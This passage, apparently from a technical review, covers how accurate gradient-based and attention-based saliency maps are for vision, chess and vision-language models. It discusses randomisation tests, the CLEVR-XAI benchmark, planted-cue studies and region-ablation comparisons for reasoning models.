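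*p* = (1 + number of random networks with *T* at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

A comparison with 20 random networks, which need no training, can give a *p*-value as low as 1/21 (0.048), and a comparison with 100 can give one as low as 1/101 (0.0099).

The paper's own experiments use language models. In one, a simple classifier used BERT's internal activity to predict whether a film review was positive. It did much better than guessing at every layer. But it did about as well with 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT, and the difference was not statistically significant at any layer.

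Suppose a researcher averages the maps of 1,000 matrix puzzles and finds that the two context panels in the bottom row get 31% of the importance given to all eight context panels, where an equal share would be 25%. With 1,000 puzzles, that difference could easily be statistically significant. But if the bottom row tends to contain more shapes, random networks may also give it a larger share. If 40 out of 100 random networks give it at least 31%, the *p*-value is 41/101, or 0.41, and the average map is no evidence that training taught the network to use that row. If none of them does, the *p*-value is 1/101, or 0.0099.

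Testing each panel separately without correcting for the number of tests would repeat the salmon mistake. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is about 34%. A simple correction divides 0.05 by 8, which lowers the threshold to 0.00625. The researcher would need at least 159 random networks to get a p-value that low.

The choice of comparison network determines what the test can rule out. A network with fully random weights shows what maps the architecture and the puzzle images produce without training. Randomising only some layers shows what those layers add. Networks trained on shuffled answers are a stricter comparison because they have learned something, but not the rules of the puzzles. However, each one has to be trained.

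A low *p*-value shows that training changed the average map, not that the network relies on the bottom row. The paper suggests that the correlation between importance scores and the measured effects of interventions is a more relevant statistic for saliency methods. On a puzzle, the researcher could blank each panel in turn and check whether blanking the highest-scoring panels lowers the logit most. The test also compares each random network's map with the effects of blanking panels in that network. If the method predicts those effects just as well as it does for the trained network, the *p*-value will be high even when the trained network's map is accurate. Researchers therefore need to report the trained network's correlation alongside the *p*-value.

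## Accuracy of the maps when the relevant objects are known

A map that passes the randomisation test depends on the network's training, but it may still highlight the wrong part of the image. To measure this error, researchers need images for which they know what the network should rely on. CLEVR comes close to meeting this need, because the program attached to each question identifies the objects the question is about.

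### The CLEVR-XAI benchmark

Arras and colleagues used CLEVR's generator to make 10,000 new scenes, each with three to ten objects in random positions, and recorded which pixels belong to each object. They wrote two sets of questions. The 39,761 simple questions ask for the shape, colour, size or material of one object. The 100,000 complex questions also involve spatial relations, comparisons and counting, and their programs have up to 24 steps.

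For a simple question, the program picks out one target object. That object's pixels form the mask, the region that a good map should highlight. The target covers an average of 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels, or 2.6%. A second mask contains every object in the scene and covers about 16% of the image.

The maps came from a Relation Network, which resembles the Wild Relation Network but compares positions within one image instead of panels. Four convolutional layers reduce the image to a 7×7 grid of vectors. The network combines every pair of these vectors with a summary of the question, adds up the results and produces a logit for each of 28 possible answers. It correctly answered 93.3% of CLEVR's test questions and 98.2% of the simple ones. Each map explains the logit of the answer the network gave, and the scores below cover only correct answers.

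The benchmark has two measures of accuracy:

mass accuracy = total score inside the mask / total score in the whole image

rank accuracy = number of the *K* highest-scoring pixels that are inside the mask / *K*

where *K* is the number of pixels in the mask. Take an image of ten pixels with a mask of three. The pixels inside the mask score 6, 3 and 1, and those outside score 4, 2 and five times 0.8. The total is 20, of which 10 is inside, so the mass accuracy is 0.5. The three highest scores are 6, 4 and 3, and two of them are inside, so the rank accuracy is 0.67. If the outside pixel with a score of 4 had scored 40 instead, the mass accuracy would fall to 0.18 but the rank accuracy would stay the same. Mass accuracy is therefore much more sensitive to a few extreme pixels.

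### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The most accurate method on this benchmark was LRP, the layer-by-layer method that Binder and colleagues also tested. Its results depend heavily on the rule for dividing each unit's share of the output, called its relevance, among the units below. Suppose a unit has received a relevance of 2, and the three units feeding into it contributed 3, 1 and −2 to its value. A contribution is a unit's activity multiplied by the connecting weight. One rule, the ε-rule, divides the relevance in proportion to all three contributions, which gives 3, 1 and −2. Another, the α₁β₀-rule, counts only the positive contributions:

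*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [ (*z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (*z*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ)⁺ ] × *R*ⱼ

Here *z*ᵢ is the activity of unit *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from unit *i* to unit *j* in the layer above, and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. The full rule also includes any positive bias. In the example, this gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and both rules keep the total at 2.

Arras and colleagues got their best results by using the α₁β₀-rule in every hidden layer, with a special rule for the pixels. Using the ε-rule in every layer gave very poor results, although it had worked well for text. The α₁β₀-rule discards negative contributions, as Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals, so it can show which object supported an answer but is less suited to showing why a network rejected an answer panel with one square too many.

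### Results on simple questions

The table gives average accuracy for the target object. "Confident" means the network gave its answer a probability above 0.99999, and "large" means the target covers more than 1,000 pixels.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, confident | Mass accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients, grey baseline | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
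| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

A map that gave every pixel the same score would have an average mass accuracy of about 0.03, so all the methods carry some information about the target. Gradient maps average 0.49, but their accuracy varies widely, with a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.17 for LRP. Asked what a large cyan ball was made of, the network correctly answered "metal" with very high confidence. LRP put 97% of its score on the ball and Integrated Gradients 96%, but the plain gradient put only 10% there. For a similar question about a large block, the plain gradient put 85% of its score on the block.

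Mass accuracy rose most with target size for the gradient (from 0.49 to 0.82) and Gradient×Input (from 0.43 to 0.77). Arras and colleagues regard questions about large objects as easier, but geometry probably contributes too, because a map that extends a few pixels past an object's outline loses a bigger share of its score when the object is small. This problem is extreme for Grad-CAM, where each cell of the 7×7 grid covers about 334 pixels and the average small target covers only 189.

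Confidence made less difference. The gradient's accuracy rose slightly with confidence, from 0.49 to 0.51. Sundararajan and colleagues had suspected that gradients shrink once a network has learned a feature well, which could have made gradient maps least informative for confident answers. LRP's accuracy rose more, perhaps because the network actually used several objects for its less certain answers.

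These are all best-case figures. Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each method and ten ways of combining the colour channels, then reported the version that scored highest on the same questions. They acknowledge this and note that someone explaining an ordinary network has no masks to tune against. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures with the black baseline that its inventors used. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend, about the same as the plain gradient's. Samek, a co-author, is also one of LRP's inventors, but the masks and code are public, so others can repeat the comparison.

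The tuning also affects what the mass scores mean. For LRP and Integrated Gradients, the best results came from squaring the relevance scores before adding them up. For the plain gradient, the best version squared the derivatives and then squared them again when combining the colours, in effect taking fourth powers. If 100 pixels on the target have a gradient of 2 and 400 pixels elsewhere have a gradient of 1, the target has 33% of the total gradient, 50% after squaring, and 80% after taking fourth powers. An ordinary gradient map, which shows absolute values, would therefore look more scattered than a mass accuracy of 0.49 suggests.

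The ranking contradicts the original randomisation tests, which the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that those tests are too far removed from the network's task. Their results show that Guided Backpropagation was doing more than tracing edges, because it put 58% of its score on the target. An edge detector would produce the same map for every question about a scene, so with 6.5 objects per scene on average, it would put roughly 15% of its score there.

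### Whether the network uses only the named object

The benchmark counts any score outside the mask as an error, which is fair only if the network relies only on the target. To check this, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which they argue the network can answer only from the target object. Accuracy barely changed, at 0.87 for LRP, 0.70 for Integrated Gradients and 0.49 for the gradient. They concluded that the network focuses mainly on the target for all types of question.

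This check is partly circular, because it uses the maps as evidence about the network. The network's accuracy is better evidence that it uses information from the target. CLEVR assigns its eight colours at random, so a network that ignored the target would name its colour correctly only about one time in eight. The network must use the target, but it may use other objects too, because to answer a question about the tiny cyan sphere, it has to find the sphere among them and may have to rule some of them out.

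Integrated Gradients put 97% of its score on objects, including 71% on the target. The 26% on other objects could be an error, or it could accurately reflect the network's search for the target. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their masks leave out shadows, which might help the network judge an object's shape. A researcher could settle these doubts by re-rendering the scene with one object recoloured or one shadow removed and measuring how the logit changes.

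The plain gradient assigned 34% of its score to the empty background, which carries no information about the answer. Feature leakage could explain some of this because objects appear in random places, but the study did not test for it.

The network's mistakes show that it does not always use the object named in the question. In one scene, it confidently called a yellow rubber ball brown. Every method put almost none of its score on the ball, and Arras and colleagues concluded from the maps that the network had used a small brown cylinder instead. In another scene, it called a small red object brown, but LRP put 88% of its score on the correct object, which suggests that the network misread the colour. Recolouring the objects could confirm both interpretations.

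A network can also get every answer right without using what a test's designers intended. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. Either object was enough to identify the image, and the designers had counted both as relevant. The network still scored 100% when shown only the edge objects, but it scored 50%, which is chance, when shown only the central ones. A map that highlighted both objects would have matched the designers' intention but been wrong about what the network used.

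### Relational questions have more than one defensible mask

For a relational question, even a full description of the scene does not determine a single correct mask. In the earlier question about the size of the cylinder to the left of the brown metal thing that is to the left of the big sphere, the network could read the size from the cylinder alone, which is a reason to include only the cylinder. But it needs the sphere and the brown thing to find the right cylinder, which is a reason to include them too. Finding them may require checking every big object and everything to the left of the sphere, so the mask might also include those objects.

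Arras and colleagues therefore made several masks from each program:

- The *unique* mask contains every object that the program has to single out. Here, these are the sphere, the brown thing and the cylinder.
- The *first-non-empty* mask adds the last group of objects that the program finds before it produces its answer. This matters for a question such as how many things are to the left of a grey cube, where the unique mask would contain only the cube.
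- The *union* mask contains every object that the program selects at any step after the first, which simply returns the whole scene.
- The *all-objects* mask ignores the question.

| Mask | Average share of image | LRP | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 5% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| First-non-empty | 6% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Union | 12% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
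| All objects | 16% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The mass accuracies in the table rise as the masks grow, partly because enlarging a mask cannot reduce the share of the score inside it. The order of the methods stays mostly the same, but the gaps between them change. LRP leads Integrated Gradients by 0.15 with the unique mask and by only 0.04 with the union mask. If the network examines the objects that the program considers and rejects, most of LRP's apparent advantage disappears.

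The program is also only one way to reach the answer. If the scene contains a single cylinder, a network can find it without using the sphere or the brown thing, and a faithful map would then highlight neither. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, describe a similar difficulty with redundant evidence, where a highlighted region is enough for the network's prediction, but so is the rest of the image alone. They conclude that the field still lacks good ground truth and an agreed measure of quality.

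Arras and colleagues excluded two kinds of complex question from these results: counting questions, because the network was less accurate on them, and questions about whether an object exists when the answer was "no", because no object then matches the description. The rules of matrix puzzles can also depend on how many shapes a panel contains or on a shape being absent, but the benchmark provides no accuracy figures for evidence of this kind.

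### Other networks and tasks

It is uncertain how far the ranking extends beyond this one network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks trained on photographs and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and a variant scored highest on most networks when the target region was a rectangle around the object, but tests with exact outlines showed that most of their advantage came from the rectangles being too easy a target.

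Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, used CLEVR-XAI scenes for a different task, deciding whether most objects were metal or rubber. The network was right 91.5% of the time. A random map would put 15.4% of its score on the objects. The plain gradient put 16.2% there, SmoothGrad 16.9% and Integrated Gradients 15.1%. These figures are far below those of Arras and colleagues, but the studies differ in that Katakam's task had no question to single out an object, the scores were not squared, and Integrated Gradients had a black baseline.

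The same paper tested small networks on 8×8 images containing a four-pixel shape. When the shape was brighter than its surroundings and could appear anywhere, 78% of the Integrated Gradients score fell on the shape. When the shape's pixels multiplied the background noise, only 6.2% did, no better than random. In a third task the label was an exclusive-or, which is closely related to same-different tasks because the answer depends on whether two values differ. Katakam concludes that every method failed on this task, but the brightest pixel of the gradient map was on the shape 21% of the time, against 5% for a random map. The published overlap scores for this task also include negative values, which an ordinary overlap cannot have, so the failure needs confirming.

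Researchers have also applied the two accuracy measures to photographs, using outlines of the labelled object. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses rank accuracy, and *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) uses mass accuracy. A network may recognise a cow partly from the grass around it, so a low score on photographs can mean either that the map is poor or that the network relies on the background. For vision-language models, *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports poor results for Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on X-rays with marked regions.

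### Planting a known cue in the training data

Another way to know what a network relies on is to add an artificial cue to its training images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag to X-rays of children's hands from one age group, so that a network could learn to identify the group by the tag. They also added tags to knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and tried stripes and a blurred background as cues. To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images from other groups and counted how often the answer switched. The answer had to switch in more than 85% of cases, and in fewer than 10% for the comparison networks that ignored the cue.

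They then measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map showing only the tag, using the structural similarity index, on which 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dog photographs, network uses tag | Dog photographs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
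| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

These scores look respectable for a network that uses the tag, but the maps of networks that ignore it often score nearly as well, and for the plain gradient on dog photographs they score better. Someone who saw a bright tag in a map could not safely conclude that the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

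Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. People who had not been warned about artificial cues did not clearly reject the flawed networks, whichever type of explanation they saw. Even with a warning, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a flawed network a median rating of 3 out of 5. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more favourably that some explanations may help to detect cues the user does not know about.

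Like a CLEVR mask, a planted cue may not mark what the network relies on if the network can also use something else. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues removed this possibility by giving each bird photograph one of two labels at random. They then altered all the images in one class, for example by adding a watermark or shifting the colours. Nothing else in the image predicted the label, so any accuracy above 50% had to come from the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy.

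For those 70 networks, almost all of the importance should have fallen within the region where the alteration could appear. No method achieved this consistently. The best, SHAP, put an average of 69% of its score in regions covering 40% of the image. Maps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was missing, although its absence was just as informative. The share of importance in the right region mostly did not rise as accuracy improved during training.

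Before using a method to explain a real network, Zhou and colleagues recommend training a network that must use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. For matrix puzzles, a researcher could choose the position of the correct answer at random and add one of eight small marks to the top-left panel to indicate it. The rest of the puzzle would then be no help, so any accuracy above the 12.5% expected by chance would have to come from the mark. If a method failed to highlight the mark, researchers would have little reason to trust it on ordinary puzzles.

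Passing would be weaker evidence, because finding one mark is much easier than finding a relation between panels. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, address this with simulated images, controlling how many boxes a network must use and how complex its reasoning must be. According to a summary by Adebayo and colleagues, the methods often highlighted irrelevant features even in simple settings, and their accuracy varied greatly between tasks.

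### A comparison with experts on chess puzzles

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) asked three strong chess players to mark the pieces important for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles, and kept the pieces that a majority marked. They used these marks to evaluate SARFA, a method that makes saliency maps by removing pieces instead of calculating gradients.

SARFA removes one piece at a time and records how the chess program's evaluations of the possible moves change. A softmax first turns the evaluations into shares. The score of a piece combines two quantities:

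*S* = 2*K*Δ*p* / (*K* + Δ*p*)

Here Δ*p* is how much the chosen move's share falls when the piece is removed. *K* is close to 1 if the other moves' shares stay the same relative to one another, and close to 0 if those relative shares change a lot. With Δ*p* = 0.4, a piece scores 0.44 if *K* is 0.5 and 0.16 if *K* is 0.1.

Comparing moves in this way has the same advantage as explaining a log-probability instead of a logit. In one position, removing White's queen makes every move much worse, though the queen plays no part in the winning idea. An older method by Iyer and colleagues, which uses only the chosen move's evaluation, highlights the queen, but SARFA does not. SARFA's maps also matched the experts' marks better than maps from that method or from another older one by Greydanus and colleagues.

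In a second experiment, forty club-level players solved fifteen puzzles each, with or without a map.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players did worse with maps from either older method than with no map. The paper's text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as slightly better than none, which contradicts its figures.

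The experiment measures how useful the maps are as hints. Each map highlights pieces connected with the program's chosen move, so a good map reveals part of the solution. The experts' marks record what people consider important, but a chess program may find the same move by a different calculation. The best evidence of what the program relied on is the effect of removing pieces, which SARFA measures directly. But SARFA removes only one piece at a time, so it can miss two pieces that serve the same purpose, just as blanking single panels can miss redundant evidence in a matrix.

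## Gradient maps for vision-language models that reason in text

Most of the networks described so far pick an answer in a single forward pass. Many vision-language models now write out their reasoning, sometimes for thousands of tokens, before they answer. A researcher can make a saliency map for any part of that text, most obviously the final answer. But the gradient of the final answer with respect to the image may be weak even when the model needed the image to reach that answer.

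### Choosing which text to explain

A vision-language model writes one token at a time, and the logits at each step depend on the image, the question and the text so far. The log-probability of a stretch of text *S* is the sum over its tokens:

log *p*(*S*) = Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | image, question, earlier text)

where *y*ₜ is the token at step *t*. The target output can be one term of this sum, the terms for one reasoning step, the terms for the final answer, or all of them.

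Suppose a model receives the matrix of squares and its answer panels as one picture, and writes: "The bottom row has three squares, then four. The next panel needs five. The answer is panel 6." Each target would probably have a different map:

| Target output | Where a faithful map would probably be bright |
|---|---|
| The word "four" | The panel with four squares |
| The first sentence | Both visible panels in the bottom row |
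| The "6" in the last sentence | Mainly the answer panels |
| The whole response | A mixture of all of these |

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one backward pass is enough to produce a map for a whole reasoning step or response. However, a pixel that makes one token more likely and another less likely can end up with a total gradient near zero. Computing a separate map for each token avoids this but requires one backward pass per token.

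Many tokens are also poor targets because they hardly depend on the image. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) compared each token's log-probability given the original image with its log-probability given a fully blurred one, keeping the earlier text the same. When asked who had made a painting, LLaVA-1.5 named Leonardo da Vinci with the original image and Vincent van Gogh with the blurred one. But once "Leon" was in the text, blurring the image barely changed the probabilities of "ardo", "da", "V" and "inci". Xing and colleagues therefore explain only the tokens whose log-probability falls by more than a set amount when the image is blurred. They also leave out the first token of each response, which often determines the structure of the sentence.

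### Why the final answer can have a weak image gradient

Long reasoning can have the same effect as "Leon" on a larger scale. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model looking for the best move in a picture of a chess position. One reasoning step lists what is on individual squares: a white rook on b4, a white pawn on d4, nothing on e4. Later steps can use this list instead of the picture.

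Let *x* be the image, *y* the reasoning text and *s*(*x*, *y*) the logit of the final answer. The image can affect *s* both directly and by changing which words the model writes in *y*. Researchers normally compute a saliency map by keeping the words fixed and taking ∂*s*/∂*x*. This gradient includes image information stored in the model's internal vectors for the earlier words, but leaves out the image's effect on which words the model writes. Because words are discrete, a tiny change to a pixel usually changes none of them, but replacing a whole panel may change a word and then the answer.

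An invented example shows how large the omission can be. Let the logit for "panel 6" be

*s* = 4*t* + 0.2*v*

where *t* is 1 if the reasoning contains "four" for the relevant panel and 0 if it contains "two", and *v* is 1 if that panel has four squares and 0 if it has two.

| Change | Word in the reasoning | Logit for "panel 6" |
|---|---|---|
| None | "four" | 4.2 |
| Replace the panel but keep the text | "four" | 4.0 |
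| Replace the panel and let the model write new text | "two" | 0 |

With the text fixed, the derivative with respect to *v* is only 0.2, so a map would show the panel as nearly irrelevant even though the answer depends almost entirely on it. Ablating the panel with the text fixed would also have only a small effect.

A dark map for a final answer can therefore mean either that the model had already written down the relevant details from the image or that it never used the image. Maps of the earlier steps can help tell these cases apart. A more direct test is to alter the image and have the model write a new response, repeating this several times if its output is partly random.

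Kang and colleagues also found weak image attribution for purely symbolic steps, such as getting *x* = 2 from 2*x* + 3 = 7. They regard this as correct because the step does not depend on the image. The step itself requires only the equation in the text, but if the model read that equation from a diagram, the value of *x* still depends on the diagram.

Some newer models do part of their reasoning in latent tokens, vectors that the model passes straight to its next step without turning them into words. Because these vectors are continuous, a gradient can run unbroken from the answer through the reasoning to the image. The reasoning may still use the image poorly. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that latent tokens responded only weakly to image changes that altered the correct answer, and proposed extra training to correct this.

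### Gradient-weighted attention and AttnLRP

Vision-language models are usually transformers, so researchers have adapted saliency methods to use their attention weights. As noted earlier, the weights alone are an unreliable measure of importance. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each weight by the derivative of the chosen token's logit with respect to that weight. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, uses a form that Hila Chefer and colleagues had introduced:

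*G* = ReLU( *A* ⊙ ∂*z*/∂*A* )

Here *A* contains the attention weights of one attention head, *z* is the token's logit, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Suppose three image tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the logit's derivatives with respect to those weights are 0.1, 2 and −1. Their scores are 0.05, 0.6 and 0. The first token receives the most attention but a low score, because a small change in that attention would hardly affect the logit.

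Shen turns these scores into a map for a whole response as follows:

1. Combine the heads in each layer, giving more weight to heads that attend most where the positive gradients are.
2. Start with each token relevant only to itself, then go through the layers, passing relevance along the combined attention scores. Later layers and layers with larger gradients count for more.
3. Read off how relevant each image token is to each word of the response.
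4. Average the words' maps, giving more weight to words that the model was confident about and that relate closely to the question.

This takes one backward pass per generated token. The result measures sensitivity to attention weights rather than to pixels, so it is not an input gradient. It also discards negative influences, as Guided Backpropagation does.

AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. In the form that Kang and colleagues give, each token's relevance is divided among the tokens it attends to:

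*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [ *A*ⱼᵢ*v*ᵢ / (Σₖ *A*ⱼₖ*v*ₖ + ε) ] × *R*ⱼ

*A*ⱼᵢ is the attention that token *j* pays to token *i*, *v*ᵢ is the information that token *i* passes on, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a real model *v*ᵢ is a vector, but this example uses single numbers. If the same three image tokens have values of 1, 4 and 1.5, their contributions are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, and the rule divides a relevance of 1 into 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15. The second token gets the largest share because it passes on more information per unit of attention. This form of the rule treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out how the image influenced them.

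### Comparing the maps with region ablation

Kang and colleagues tested how well several methods predict the effect of removing parts of an image. They used four models that write long reasoning before answering: Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, MiMo-VL-7B-RL and Cosmos-Reason1-7B. The tests covered five types of task, none of them matrix puzzles: mathematics with diagrams, school science, questions about documents, writing code to reproduce a chart or web page, and general questions about photographs.

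A separate vision network first divided each image into between 16 and 128 regions, grouping patches that looked alike. To ablate a region, the researchers stopped the model from attending to its tokens in every layer. They kept the original text and measured how much less likely each token became:

Δ = log *p*(*y*ₜ | whole image, earlier text) − log *p*(*y*ₜ | image without the region, earlier text)

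Adding up Δ over the tokens of a reasoning step gives the region's effect on that step.

They scored each method in two ways. The agreement score is the rank correlation between a method's predicted ablation effects and the measured ones, so 1 means a perfect ordering. The top-5 drop is the fall in the text's log-probability when the five regions that a method ranks highest are all removed. With natural logarithms, a drop of 1 means that the text became about 37% as probable as before.

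The table gives averages over the five task types for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with the agreement scores for the other three models in the last column.

| Method | Agreement | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens | Agreement, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.29–0.31 |
| Attention weights | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 | 0.40–0.41 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 | 0.62–0.64 |
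| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 | 0.67–0.69 |
| Learned estimator | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 | 0.70 |

Token activation maps multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector that the attended token passes on. The input gradient takes the length of the gradient of the token's log-probability at each image patch and adds up these lengths over the patches in a region.

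The plain gradient did much better than attention weights on all four models. It generally did worse than AttnLRP, but not in every case. On Qwen3-VL, AttnLRP scored higher in mathematics (0.76 to 0.63), but the gradient scored higher in science (0.71 to 0.66).

The score of 0.31 for random numbers is surprising, because random rankings should have an average correlation of zero. It could arise if random scores are added up over each region's patches, because larger regions would then get higher scores and removing them probably does more harm. It could also arise if the reference includes removing several regions at once, because random positive scores would then correctly predict that removing more regions has a larger effect. In either case, a method could score above zero just by tracking how much of the image is missing. The other scores are therefore better compared with 0.31 than with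 zero, which makes attention weights look particularly weak.

A second result suggests that the reference involves several regions at once. Kang and colleagues tested direct ablation as a competing method, and it scored only 0.72 on average across all models and tasks. Direct ablation would have scored 1 if the reference had consisted of the same single-region ablations. The gap would make sense if the effects of removing regions are not additive, as happens when two panels contain redundant evidence.

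The learned estimator is a weighted sum of attention weights, with one adjustable number for each head in each layer, 1,152 in the largest case they describe. To train it, the researchers removed 32 random combinations of regions from each of 2,000 examples and fitted the numbers to predict the effects. Training it on the kind of measurement they used to score it gave it an advantage that the gradient did not have. When they trained it only on mathematics, its agreement on documents was 0.54, below the input gradient's 0.65. Using it on matrix puzzles would probably require training it on similar images first.

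The estimator's main advantage is speed. At the rates in the table, a 2,000-token response would take more than nine minutes with input gradients and about five seconds with the estimator, which first needs roughly 4.5 hours of training on one graphics processor. A researcher studying a few puzzles may need neither method, because a single forward pass over the completed text gives the log-probability of every token. For a puzzle with 16 panels, 17 passes, one with the puzzle intact and one with each panel blanked, would measure how blanking each panel affects every word.

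When a gradient map agrees with ablation, this is evidence of what the model relies on, but not of the strategy it uses. For example, Kang and colleagues note that when a model has to count identical objects, the map often highlights all of them at once, so it cannot show whether the model counted them one by one.

Even as evidence of reliance, these scores are limited. The ablations keep the earlier text, so they miss any effect the image had through that text. They also remove a region's tokens only after the model's vision encoder has mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens may still carry some of what the region contained.

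Kang and colleagues also tracked how the estimator's region scores changed from one reasoning step to the next. They compared 1,500 successful Qwen3-VL responses with 1,500 unsuccessful ones, dividing the total distance the scores moved by the distance between their start and end points. The ratio averaged 13.7 for successes and 25.4 for failures. They interpret the higher ratio as a sign that failing models keep switching between hypotheses.

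The difference could also come from the estimator, which the researchers trained only on responses with correct final answers. They report that its accuracy falls about 20% of the way through incorrect responses. Less accurate estimates could make the scores jump around even if the model relied on the same regions throughout. Repeating the comparison with direct ablation would show how much of the difference remains.

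### Plausible maps and correct answers

Several studies have found that whether a model focuses on the right part of an image does not reliably predict whether it answers correctly, although people often expect it to. The studies measure focus in different ways.

Xing and colleagues search for a mask instead of calculating a plain gradient map. The best mask is a small, smooth area of the image. Blurring that area lowers the probability of the words that depend on the image, and keeping only that area sharp restores it. They first removed questions that the models could answer in much the same way without the image, which left between 34% and 47% of each of three test sets. They then took 100 samples and judged whether the areas three models focused on matched human intuition.

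All three models tended to answer questions about the overall scene correctly, with a plausible focus. They often failed spatial and reasoning questions even when they focused on the relevant region. One model, Cambrian, counted well but often focused on areas that people would not expect. Because people judged the maps, these results are evidence about plausibility. But the mask search measures the effect of blurring, so when a model answers wrongly with the right region highlighted, it may well have relied on that region and misinterpreted it.

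Shen found cases where a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, answered correctly but its map was unexpected. When asked what type of tennis court was in a photograph, people mostly looked at the player, but the map highlighted the clay surface and the lines. When asked whether some rowers were going forwards or backwards, people looked at the boat, but the map highlighted the oars and the splash. In both cases, the highlighted regions were arguably better evidence than what people had looked at.

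Shen also attributes wrong answers to misplaced saliency. In one example, the model described a men's toilet as unisex, and the map highlighted the sinks but not the urinal. But the model's response mentioned both urinals and sinks, so it had evidently detected both. It may instead have drawn the wrong conclusion about who uses urinals, which no map of image regions could show. Editing the sinks out of the photograph would test Shen's explanation.

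The two studies also disagree about whether such models focus where people do. Against a set of human attention maps, Xing and colleagues report rank correlations of about −0.20 for two models, while Shen reports 0.25 for Qwen2.5-VL. Shen argues that the earlier result may be an artefact of a method that favours small, scattered areas. The studies used different models and possibly different images, so their results are not directly comparable. Shen's own tests are better evidence that the method matters. With the same model, removing the extra weight on later layers changed the correlation from 0.25 to −0.17, which reverses the conclusion about the model.

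Shen tested faithfulness separately by deleting the highest-ranked patches. The *GLIMPSE* maps did better than the other methods, but the human attention maps did slightly better still. For these everyday questions, where people looked was a good guide to which parts of the image the model relied on. That may not hold for puzzles, where a model can take a shortcut that no person would use.

In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied attention weights rather than gradients, using three models and 3,090 questions. They measured how concentrated each attention map was by counting its separate clusters and calculating its entropy. The correlations with correctness were 0.001 and −0.012, both indistinguishable from zero. In 15% of the failures, attention was tightly focused on the relevant objects. For instance, a model shown a dog with a red collar focused sharply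 on one area and answered that the dog had no collar. Attention was scattered in 22% of the correct cases, often on questions such as whether it was a rainy day, for which the evidence may be spread across the whole picture.

The near-zero correlations are less damaging to attention maps than they look, because cluster counts and entropy measure how concentrated attention is but not where it falls. A map focused tightly on the wrong object would still count as well focused. Mann and colleagues also found that the attended areas mattered. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in one model and 11.3 in another. Masking a random 30% would show how much of that loss was due to the choice of patches.

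### The attention analysis in *Mind's Eye*

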